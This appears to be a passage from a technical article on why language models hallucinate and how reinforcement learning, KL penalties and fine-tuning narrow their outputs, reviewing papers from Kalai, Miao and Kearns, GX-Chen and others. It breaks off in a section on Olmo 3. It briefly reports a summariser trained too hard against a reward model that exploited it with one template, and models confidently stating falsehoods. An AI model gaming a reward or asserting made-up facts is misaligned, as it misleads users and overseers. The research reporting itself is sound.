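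Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\ln \hat{p}(x)$ over real text. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probability of every output in $T$, the set above the threshold, by a factor $s$ and then rescaling the distribution to sum to one. At $s = 1$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ is $\hat{p}(T) - p(T)$, whose size is $\delta$. Suppose the model puts 90% of its probability on $T$, but only 80% of real text is in $T$. The derivative is then 0.1, so lowering $s$ slightly would reduce the loss. At $s = 0.44$, the model's probability on $T$ falls to 80% and the loss drops by 0.04 nats per output. If no small change in $s$ from 1 can reduce the loss, $\delta$ is zero.

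This reasoning holds only if the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment, and it concerns the loss on new text. A model that only repeated its training examples would have a low training loss and no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large because it would give no probability to many of the outputs in new text.

Some evidence suggests that real base models are calibrated in a stronger sense. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but reinforcement learning later made the match worse. The theorem applies to any model fitted to a distribution of text, whether or not it predicts one token at a time.

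### Facts that appear once

The bound is most useful for arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from patterns in the data. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the others. If the answer never appears in the training text, training cannot depend on it, so on average the classifier does no better than a coin toss on that question. The bound doubles this error rate of one half, which puts the model's error rate on unseen facts near 100% before the corrections.

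The remaining problem is to estimate how often a question will concern an unseen fact. Good–Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, does this by counting singletons, the items that occur exactly once in a sample. If we remove one of $N$ examples at random, the chance that its item does not appear in the remaining examples is the number of singletons divided by $N$. The removed example is like a fresh draw, so this fraction estimates the probability that the next draw will be an unseen item.

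Let $\mathrm{sr}$ be the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. With at least 99% probability,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. Suppose a corpus gives birthdays 100 million times, with 20 million people appearing once and 8 million appearing ten times each. The singleton rate is 20%, because it is a share of mentions. (As a share of people it would be 71%.) The correction for the number of dates is 0.5 percentage points and the correction for sampling is 1.5, so the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time, less $\delta$. With only 10,000 mentions, the sampling correction alone would be 90 points and the bound would be useless.

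Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated algorithm that almost reaches this limit, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in the example. It memorises every birthday it sees, including those that appear once, and makes errors only about people whose birthdays it never saw. The number of singletons therefore indicates how many facts are missing from the training data, but the model need not be wrong about the singletons.

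The 20% figure also holds only if questions follow the same distribution as the training text. Users would see fewer errors if they asked mainly about celebrities, and more if they asked about their neighbours. Almost every mention of a capital city repeats a fact found elsewhere, so the bound for capitals is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Many real facts are only partly arbitrary. For example, a first name gives some clue to a year of birth, so a model could guess the year better than chance.

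### How a model could avoid these errors

Three hypothetical models know every birthday in the training text but respond differently to the 20% of questions about birthdays that are not in it. In this example, the text always gives a date and never "I don't know".

| Response to an unseen birthday | Error rate | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| A random date, each with probability 1/365 | 19.9% | 0 |
| One arbitrary date, the same every time | 19.9% | 19.9% |
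| "I don't know" | 0 | 20% |

The theorem guarantees errors only for the first model. For the other two, $\delta$ cancels the singleton rate and the bound falls to zero or below. The third model makes no errors, so Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover, respond "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate.

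Pretraining penalises answering "I don't know". When an unseen birthday appears in new text, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of $\ln 365$, or 5.9 nats. A model that put 99% of its probability on "I don't know" and spread the rest evenly over the dates would have a loss of 10.5 nats, and one that always abstained would have an infinite loss. Adding abstentions to the training text would not solve the problem. If 30% of the questions about obscure people's birthdays in that text were answered with "I don't know", a calibrated model would learn to abstain about 30% of the time and guess a date otherwise.

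The first two models have the same error rate, but only the second is confident, meaning it gives its answer a high probability. The first gives each wrong date a probability of 0.3%, although a user who sees only one answer cannot tell this. The theorem therefore explains why a base model states falsehoods, but it does not imply that the model gives any particular falsehood a high probability. Kalai and colleagues give an example from DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained chatbot. They asked it three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

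### Testing the singleton bound

In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the version of the theory that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, which had no prompts or abstentions. In that version, the error rate is at least the singleton rate minus miscalibration, apart from small terms. Miscalibration here is the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, measured across many bins instead of at one threshold.

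Miao and Kearns first experimented with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100% by controlling how often records repeated. As the singleton rate rose, the share of false records the models generated rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%.

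At a singleton rate of 20%, that line gives an error rate of about 10%, half of what the simplest reading of the theorem predicts. This is consistent with the bound, because miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate and the bound subtracts it. However, a singleton rate alone cannot set a minimum error rate for a model whose miscalibration is unknown. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship changed with the type of model and the data, and they treat the theorem as a qualitative guide.

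The researchers then deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to 312 of 5,000 training records. This halved the bigram models' false outputs in some cases, even though the singleton rate stayed the same. Giving every record extra weight eliminated the effect because it restored the original proportions.

The second set of experiments used four small transformers fine-tuned on 10,000 invented biographies. For T5-Small, with a singleton rate of 28%, errors in freely generated biographies fell by about 40% when 5% of the examples were repeated ten times in the last third of training. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level. Without the repetition, accuracy would have kept improving slowly and errors would have remained high.

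Timing had the opposite effect on two GPT-2 models, which are decoder-only, like most chatbots. Repeating examples late in training increased their errors, and repeating them early reduced errors by 8–10%. Miscalibration therefore allows a lower error rate but doesn't guarantee one, and the theorem implies no more than that. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model could become predisposed to mention the repeated facts. The method would then reduce false statements by narrowing the model's outputs, exchanging confident error for mode collapse.

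Kalai and colleagues cite Miao and Kearns's work as largely corroborating their own theory. The experiments support the direction of the relationship, but they used bigram models and fine-tuning on synthetic facts, so they do not show how large the effect is in pretraining. The test was also not fully independent. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the version published in February 2026 lists two reviewers whose initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala.

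### Poor models, unfamiliar prompts and false text

Some errors occur even when the training data contain everything a model needs. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model sees only "out of" and must respond to both in the same way. It cannot favour "her mind" in one case and "his mind" in the other, so if the two prompts are equally common, its error rate is at least one half. This follows from a separate theorem for questions with exactly one valid answer, which needs no assumption about calibration:

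$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}$$

Here $C$ is the smallest number of choices for any question, and $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can achieve by thresholding its probabilities. With two choices and an $\mathrm{opt}$ of one half, the bound is one half.

Letter counting may be a modern example of errors caused by a poor model. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues take the difference as a sign that V3 was a poor model for the task, assuming that the two had similar training data.

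Invented academic references are harder to explain with singletons. Publications tend to appear in many places, such as web pages, CVs and other papers' bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet chatbots have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues point out that their theorem gives a lower bound, so the error rate can be higher, and suggest that networks may store references poorly. That is plausible, but a high error rate on frequently repeated facts cannot be evidence against a lower bound.

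Prompts can differ from what is common in the training text, which researchers call distribution shift. A model might answer "lead" when someone asks whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because the usual question compares the materials without giving equal weights. Training text also contains falsehoods, which a model can copy. Kalai and colleagues don't formally analyze this source of error, but they expect it to push error rates above their bounds.

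They also leave out errors that arise because the prompt lacks necessary context, as when a user asks about "phones" and means landlines. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proposes that reliability in such cases is limited to the fraction of the uncertainty about the desired output that the prompt removes. If there are four equally likely answers and the prompt rules out two, it removes one of two bits, so the limit is 0.5 for a model of any size. More context can raise the limit. For creative writing, however, the measure treats a prompt that allows many acceptable stories as limiting reliability, even though any of those stories might satisfy the user.

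### Calibration over meanings

A calibrated base model should spread its probability across several answers when it doesn't know the right one. Token probabilities don't show this directly, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence in the meaning. They sampled several answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and had another language model reduce each answer to a short standard form. The model's semantic confidence is the share of samples that agree with the most common answer. If 70 of 100 samples mean "Paris", 20 mean "Rome" and 10 mean "Berlin", the confidence is 70%. If the model is calibrated, the most common answer is right for 70% of the questions with that confidence.

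It is surprising that next-token training could produce this kind of calibration, since nothing in the training refers to meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by extending the argument about rescaling. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%. It could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every phrasing of its most probable answer on those questions. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment from a family of this kind would reduce its loss.

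A language model has to make such an adjustment one token at a time, so before it settles on the wording, it needs an internal estimate of how likely it is that its answer will mean "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that a model learns the adjustment during pretraining when this estimate is easy to learn. They have proved only weaker versions of this part of the argument, so it relies more on experiments.

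The conjecture predicts good calibration when a base model answers directly, but allows poor calibration when it first reasons at length, because the model may be unable to predict which answer its reasoning will reach. Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and post-trained models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. They asked each model for a single word, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any of the three styles.

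Base models can therefore carry usable information about their uncertainty, at least on questions like these, but extracting it requires sampling repeatedly and treating disagreement between the samples as a sign of uncertainty.

Repeated sampling does not reveal an error when the training text itself is wrong. If 90% of the passages that answer a question repeat the same myth, a model that matches the text will also repeat it about 90% of the time, and so will have high confidence in a false answer. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues allows for this because it requires the model's loss to be close to a local optimum on each set of test questions separately. That is unlikely for a set that researchers build around misconceptions, such as TruthfulQA.

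## How maximising reward narrows outputs

Pretraining penalises a model for giving too little probability to anything people write. Reinforcement learning instead raises the average reward of the model's own outputs, which can be high even if the model repeats one good answer. Whether the usual KL penalty preserves variety depends on how varied the outputs are in the distribution that maximises reward minus the penalty, and on whether training reaches that distribution.

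### The distribution that training aims for

For a given prompt, let $R(y)$ be the reward for answer $y$, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. Training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and the KL divergence is in nats. The best possible distribution is

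$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Writing out $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ and rearranging it gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\,\big[\ln Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\big]$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, so $J$ is highest when the KL divergence is zero, at $\pi = \pi^*$. Maximising reward with this penalty is therefore the same as fitting the model to $\pi^*$ under reverse KL.

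$Z$ cancels when we compare two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose the reference model gives two stories the same probability, and their rewards differ by 0.1. At $\beta = 0.02$, the higher-reward story becomes $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as the other, so it gets 99.3% of their combined probability. The ratio is about $10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.001$, which *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes as a common setting. A reward model rarely gives two good stories exactly the same score, so a difference too small to matter to any reader can eliminate one of them.

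When two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1, and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. Equal rewards are normal in RLVR, where every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. If the reference model uses one correct method nine times as often as another, so does the target at every value of $\beta$, and weakening the penalty does not make the rarer method more common relative to the other.

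GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective specifies a narrow target, so a model can lose variety even with perfect optimisation and unlimited computing power. In their ICLR 2026 version, they add that this happens under common settings whatever the optimisation algorithm. They call a target multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability, and neither example meets this definition. Unequal rewards make the target narrower than the reference model. When rewards are equal, the target only preserves any imbalance already in the reference model, so if that model spread its probability evenly over a hundred correct proofs, the target would too. "Designed to mode collapse" therefore fairly describes training on graded scores but is too strong for right-or-wrong rewards.

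A rare answer can become more likely than a common one if its reward is higher. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one cluster of answers had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and another had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula makes them equally likely at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.13$, and the trained model switched from the common cluster to the rarer one between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$. Lowering $\beta$ therefore changes which mode is more likely, and the target includes both only near the value of $\beta$ that makes them equally likely.

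### Forward KL as the penalty

Because forward KL heavily penalises missing modes, it may seem an obvious cure. GX-Chen and colleagues show that subtracting $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ from the reward leads to a different target:

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so the 9 to 1 ratio survives here as well. For the two equally likely stories with a reward gap of 0.1, the better story's share is:

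| $\beta$ | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 71% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 91% |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | 99.5% |

Forward KL still produces a narrow target when the penalty is weak, but the weaker story keeps enough probability that a user could find it by sampling a few hundred times. The target is narrow because training trades the forward KL penalty against reward, and reward dominates when $\beta$ is small. The intuition that forward KL covers modes applies when a model is only fitting a fixed distribution.

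### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

The same formula turns mild disagreement among raters into near-certainty. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ equal the difference between their rewards. If a share $p$ of raters prefer $y$, the reward gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the target becomes

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\,\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

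Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive that both RLHF and DPO raise the odds of raters preferring one answer over another to the power of $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty. They interpret this as a result about social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The model reproduces the raters' own proportions only when $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an 80–20 split, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes $4^{10}$, about a million to one, so the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. They put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, and at 0.01 even a 51–49 split produces the slightly preferred answer 98% of the time.

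Reproducing the split in raters' choices is not always desirable, as Slocum and colleagues acknowledge. If 20% of raters chose the worse answer by mistake, a model that copied them would give that answer a fifth of the time. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and researchers attribute much of this disagreement to noise. Where it is noise, amplifying the majority works like taking a vote. However, the formula does not distinguish careless clicks from considered minority views.

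### Nonzero probabilities

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) argue in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but their proof shows only that the best model gives every output a positive probability. If the reference model's probabilities are all positive, multiplying them by an exponential keeps them positive. An output with a probability of $10^{-43}$ meets this condition but will never appear in practice. A softmax gives the same guarantee without any penalty. Juneja and colleagues also note that the best model concentrates on the highest-reward outputs as the penalty's coefficient approaches zero, so it can still collapse in practice when the coefficient is small.

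### Why scoring single outputs cannot favour variety

A reward function scores one answer at a time, so the reward cannot depend on how varied the model's answers are as a whole. Suppose two correct proofs of a theorem each earn a reward of 1. A model's average reward is then 1 whether it always gives the first proof, always gives the second or alternates between them.

If each output has a fixed score, a model that always produces the highest-scoring output gets at least as much reward on average as one that varies its outputs, because an average cannot exceed the highest score in it. Making the scores more precise would not change this. A GAN's discriminator can learn to give an overused image a lower score, but a program that checks answers to mathematics problems scores an answer the same way however often the model produces it.

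Dymetman points out that with right-or-wrong rewards, infinitely many distributions tie for the best average reward, and the KL penalty breaks the tie. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the target approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled, which he calls the filtered model. Getting close to it rarely requires a very weak penalty. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, a target with $\beta = 0.1$ is right 99.96% of the time.

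The filtered model gives every correct answer a higher probability than the reference model did. Suppose a reference model solves a problem by method A 45% of the time and by method B 5% of the time, and is wrong the other 50%. The filtered model then uses A 90% of the time and B 10%. If real training makes B rarer than 5%, the filtered model it targets cannot be the reason.

### Collapse on the way to the target

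One possible reason is that common answers get larger updates. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simple model that applies a softmax to one adjustable score per outcome. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. When training follows the exact gradient of the average reward,

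$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

At the start of the example, A and B both have an advantage of 0.5. A's score rises nine times as fast because A is nine times as common, which makes it more common still. Solving the equations for this example gives the last row below:

| | Method A | Method B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Filtered model | 90% | 10% | 0% |
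| Gradient training on reward alone, on reaching 99% accuracy | 97.8% | 1.2% | 1.0% |

Method B is correct, and training has made it rarer than it was to begin with.

Sinha and colleagues go too far in saying that this happens whatever the optimisation algorithm and that a KL penalty does not remove it. The natural gradient, another standard update rule, cancels the factor $p_i$, so A and B would stay at 9 to 1. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back towards 9 to 1, but the pull is proportional to $\beta$ and so is weak in many real training runs. The feedback also slows as wrong answers disappear, because every advantage shrinks towards zero.

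A model's outputs can keep getting less varied after it stops making mistakes. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer transformer to find routes through a network of 100 points, where most pairs of points had several valid routes between them. They used policy gradient, the family of methods behind most reinforcement learning for language models. They proved that when the reward is 1 for a valid route and 0 otherwise, each update is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. The variety of routes kept falling after training accuracy reached 100%. Random sampling is enough to cause this, because each batch reinforces only the routes it happens to contain, and a route that drops out of the samples is no longer reinforced. A KL penalty preserved some of the variety but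 reduced accuracy.

The same team also tried Q-learning, which trains the network to predict the future reward of each possible step. Two equally good steps should get equal predictions, however often the model has tried them. The method preserved variety at convergence, but it worked properly only with rewards for individual steps, because a reward for the finished route alone biased the predictions.

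### When the model cannot represent the target

A network may also be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The trained model generates each token from only the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it generates the last. It can still guarantee a correct sequence by repeating one token throughout.

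Training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 at $\beta = 0.2$, and on 000 alone at $\beta = 0.1$. The filtered model would have given about half its probability to the six correct sequences that the trained model almost never produces.

Dymetman attributes the collapse to the gap between the model and the target, but this explains only part of it. The model can produce all three repeated sequences and nothing else. If it did so in proportion to their original probabilities, it would score higher on the objective than if it produced only 000, because it would be just as accurate and closer to the reference model. The final narrowing, from three sequences to one, must therefore come from the path training took. When Dymetman gave the model enough memory to represent the target, training still collapsed for small $\beta$, though much less if it started from a solution for a moderate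 $\beta$.

Fitting the same limited model to the filtered distribution under forward KL kept its outputs varied, but only 39% of them were correct. A model that is too weak for its task must lose some variety to be accurate.

### Entropy and performance

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured this price in RLVR runs. They found that a model's test performance $R$ and the average entropy $H$ of its next-token distribution followed a simple curve:

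$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of $b - a$ when entropy reaches 0. Equal reductions in entropy add less and less. If $a$ is 0.1, lowering the entropy from 1 to 0.5 nats adds 10.7 percentage points to performance, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0 adds 6.5.

Their explanation resembles that of Sinha and colleagues at the level of single tokens. Entropy falls when training most reinforces tokens that were already likely, which they found was the case through most of training. When they limited how much training could update the small share of tokens that contributed most to the effect, entropy stayed higher and performance improved. The curve therefore describes ordinary training runs, not a fixed trade-off between variety and accuracy. A fall in token entropy may also just mean fewer mistakes.

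### What pass@k shows

Pass@k comes closer to measuring whether a model has lost correct answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and that the model loses some other solutions during training.

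The filtered model could not have a lower pass@k than the base model on the training problems, because it raises the success rate on every problem the base model has any chance of solving. A drop in pass@k therefore points to the learning dynamics, the limits of the network, or changes that spread from the training problems to the test problems.

Critics replied that pass@k counts lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another language model judged its reasoning correct. On that measure, the trained model they studied stayed ahead of its base model for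 every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the base models' rare successes by hand and found that the models had produced at least one sound solution to most of these problems, so guessing probably explains only part of the crossover.

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer than usual, on more kinds of task, with a KL penalty and occasional resets of the reference model. The trained model beat its base model across values of k, and solved some problems that the base model failed at regardless of the number of attempts. The gains were largest where the base model was weakest. This is strong evidence that RLVR does not always shrink the set of problems a model can solve, and it is consistent with the finding that ordinary runs often do. The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 kept most of their diversity, which likewise shows that the outcome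 depends on the training recipe.

A stable pass@k does not rule out mode collapse. A model that could once solve each problem by five methods, but now uses only one, would score as high as before.

### Changing the objective

If the objective causes the narrowing, changing it should restore variety. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). MARA picks an anchor $z$, the good answer that the reference model finds most likely, and replaces the reward of every answer above a quality threshold with

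$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta\,\big[\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]$$

Putting this reward into the formula for $\pi^*$ cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, so all the good answers get equal probability. The change in reward is small. If the reference model produces two correct methods in a 9 to 1 ratio and $\beta = 0.02$, the rarer one gets a reward of 1.044 instead of 1.

In the simplest test, a language model with 3 billion parameters earned a reward for printing either 1 or 2. Under the ordinary reward, all but one of the runs ended up printing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model preferred. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often. A small change to the reward can therefore prevent the collapse, but this result does not show that the ordinary target caused it. That target would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it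 could never have favoured 2. The runs that settled on a single number, especially any that settled on 2, departed from the target.

A second experiment trained a chatbot with 1.7 billion parameters on open-ended requests. GRPO and RLOO are standard algorithms that compare each answer with others sampled for the same prompt:

| Training | Score from a separate reward model | Word-sequence diversity | Embedding diversity | Functionally distinct answers |
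|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Quality and variety of wording improved, but embedding diversity fell by at least 12% under every method, including MARA, even though the project page says that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality. The standard errors in the last column are about 0.25, so only the forward KL version shows a convincing gain in that column. One likely reason for the fall in embedding diversity is that MARA gives equal weight to strings rather than meanings. If one idea has a thousand good phrasings and another has ten, a target that treats every phrasing equally makes the first idea a hundred times more likely than the second.

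Sinha and colleagues tested inverse-probability scaling, which divides the reward for each outcome by how often that outcome appears among the current samples. An outcome that makes up half of a batch gets twice its usual reward, and one that makes up a tenth gets ten times. This cancels the advantage of being common, and training converges to a distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

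The first experiment used a grid with two destinations that earned the same reward, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. The model trained with GRPO found both early in training but eventually went almost always to the one with 35 routes. Choosing evenly among the 42 successful routes would have taken it there 83% of the time, so the number of routes does not fully explain the result. With inverse-probability scaling, the model kept visiting both.

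The scaling also worked for language models on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions that a program can list in full. The share of valid solutions each trained model found rose from 16% under GRPO to 44% with the scaling for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional structures, and from 10% to 61% for logical rules. These are the largest effects in any of these tests. However, the results on causal graphs ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the settings, and were lowest when each batch had only four samples, too few to estimate how common an outcome is. The method also requires a way to tell when two outputs are the same outcome, which is easy for graphs but hard for stories. Because the scaling changes both the target and the size of the updates, its success does not show which of the two had caused the collapse.

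Both teams also reported gains in drug design over REINVENT, an established method, but their baselines are hard to compare. On one task, REINVENT found 5,433 good molecules in the tests by GX-Chen and colleagues but only one in those by Sinha and colleagues, who allowed it fewer attempts.

Slocum and colleagues changed the penalty instead of the reward. KL divergence from the reference model is the cross-entropy between the two models minus the trained model's own entropy, and the usual objective gives both terms the same weight, $\beta$. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy a separate weight $\alpha$, which leads to the target

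$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{R(y)/\alpha}$$

This target is the usual one at a temperature of $\alpha/\beta$, applied to whole answers rather than to each token. With $\alpha = 1$ and a neutral reference model, an 80–20 preference stays at 80–20. A chatbot with 7 billion parameters fine-tuned this way produced more varied text than one trained with DPO, with less damage to quality than raising the ordinary sampling temperature. The best results came from values of $\alpha$ between $\beta$ and 1, since quality declined as the model approached proportional representation.

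Studies appear to disagree about how much the type of KL divergence matters. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) attributes much of the loss of diversity in RLVR to reverse KL, and reports that penalties based on forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k on mathematics and database queries. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the type of KL matters less than the strength of the penalty and the rewards, and found that neither forward nor reverse KL prevented collapse on its own.

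Both can be right, because the argument about targets assumes that training reaches the optimum. Li et al. compute their forward KL penalty on answers sampled from the initial model, so training keeps returning to correct methods that the current model has almost stopped using. A reverse KL penalty uses the current model's own samples, and once a method disappears from those, nothing in the batch shows that it is missing.

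## How training examples and raters' preferences narrow outputs

The formula for the best distribution under a KL penalty takes the reference model and the raters' judgements as given. Both come from data, which can narrow a model without reinforcement learning. An early sign of this came in 2022, when researchers blamed RLHF for the behaviour of a model that OpenAI had trained in another way.

### The text-davinci-002 dispute

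*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a researcher who writes as janus, compares OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with davinci, an older base model. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When janus reworded the request, the newer model's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to 70%. When the prompt described a fair die, its most likely answer was the highest number.

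When asked "Are bugs real?", the model gave almost the same reply on every run, saying that the question had no single answer. It often gave the next token of this reply a probability above 99%. When janus changed some words in the middle and let the model continue, it usually returned to the same ending, which janus called an attractor. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense before the model produced other sensible answers.

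Some prompts avoided the collapse. The numbers were spread much more evenly when the prompt imitated a Python session, but the effect was smaller when janus put the same code inside a chat.

Janus and many others attributed all this to RLHF. Janus corrected the post after learning that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. OpenAI later disclosed that it had used supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Other researchers tried the random-number prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the preference for 97 did not appear. Across four such prompts, they found that the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

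These tests are weak evidence that RLHF preserves variety, because they mostly measured the entropy of a single token. A model can have many options for each token and still end every story in the same way. Janus cites an RLHF model whose stories kept ending at wedding parties. Janus also cites a summariser that OpenAI had trained too hard against a reward model, which wrote almost every summary from one template that included spelling mistakes.

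The episode shows that a model can become very narrow when supervised fine-tuning is the last stage of its training, but not what caused the narrowing. An OpenAI researcher said the top-rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models, so fine-tuning may have copied a habit that RLHF had created in one of them. Nobody outside the company could check this because OpenAI did not release the data.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

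Olmo 3's public data and intermediate models make that kind of check possible. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, sampling 16 answers per prompt. The versions come from three lines of training:

- **Think** had about 2.3 million worked solutions as its SFT examples, all written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- **Instruct** went through SFT, DPO and RLVR like Think, but its SFT examples came from more sources, including three GPT models, and left out the reasoning.
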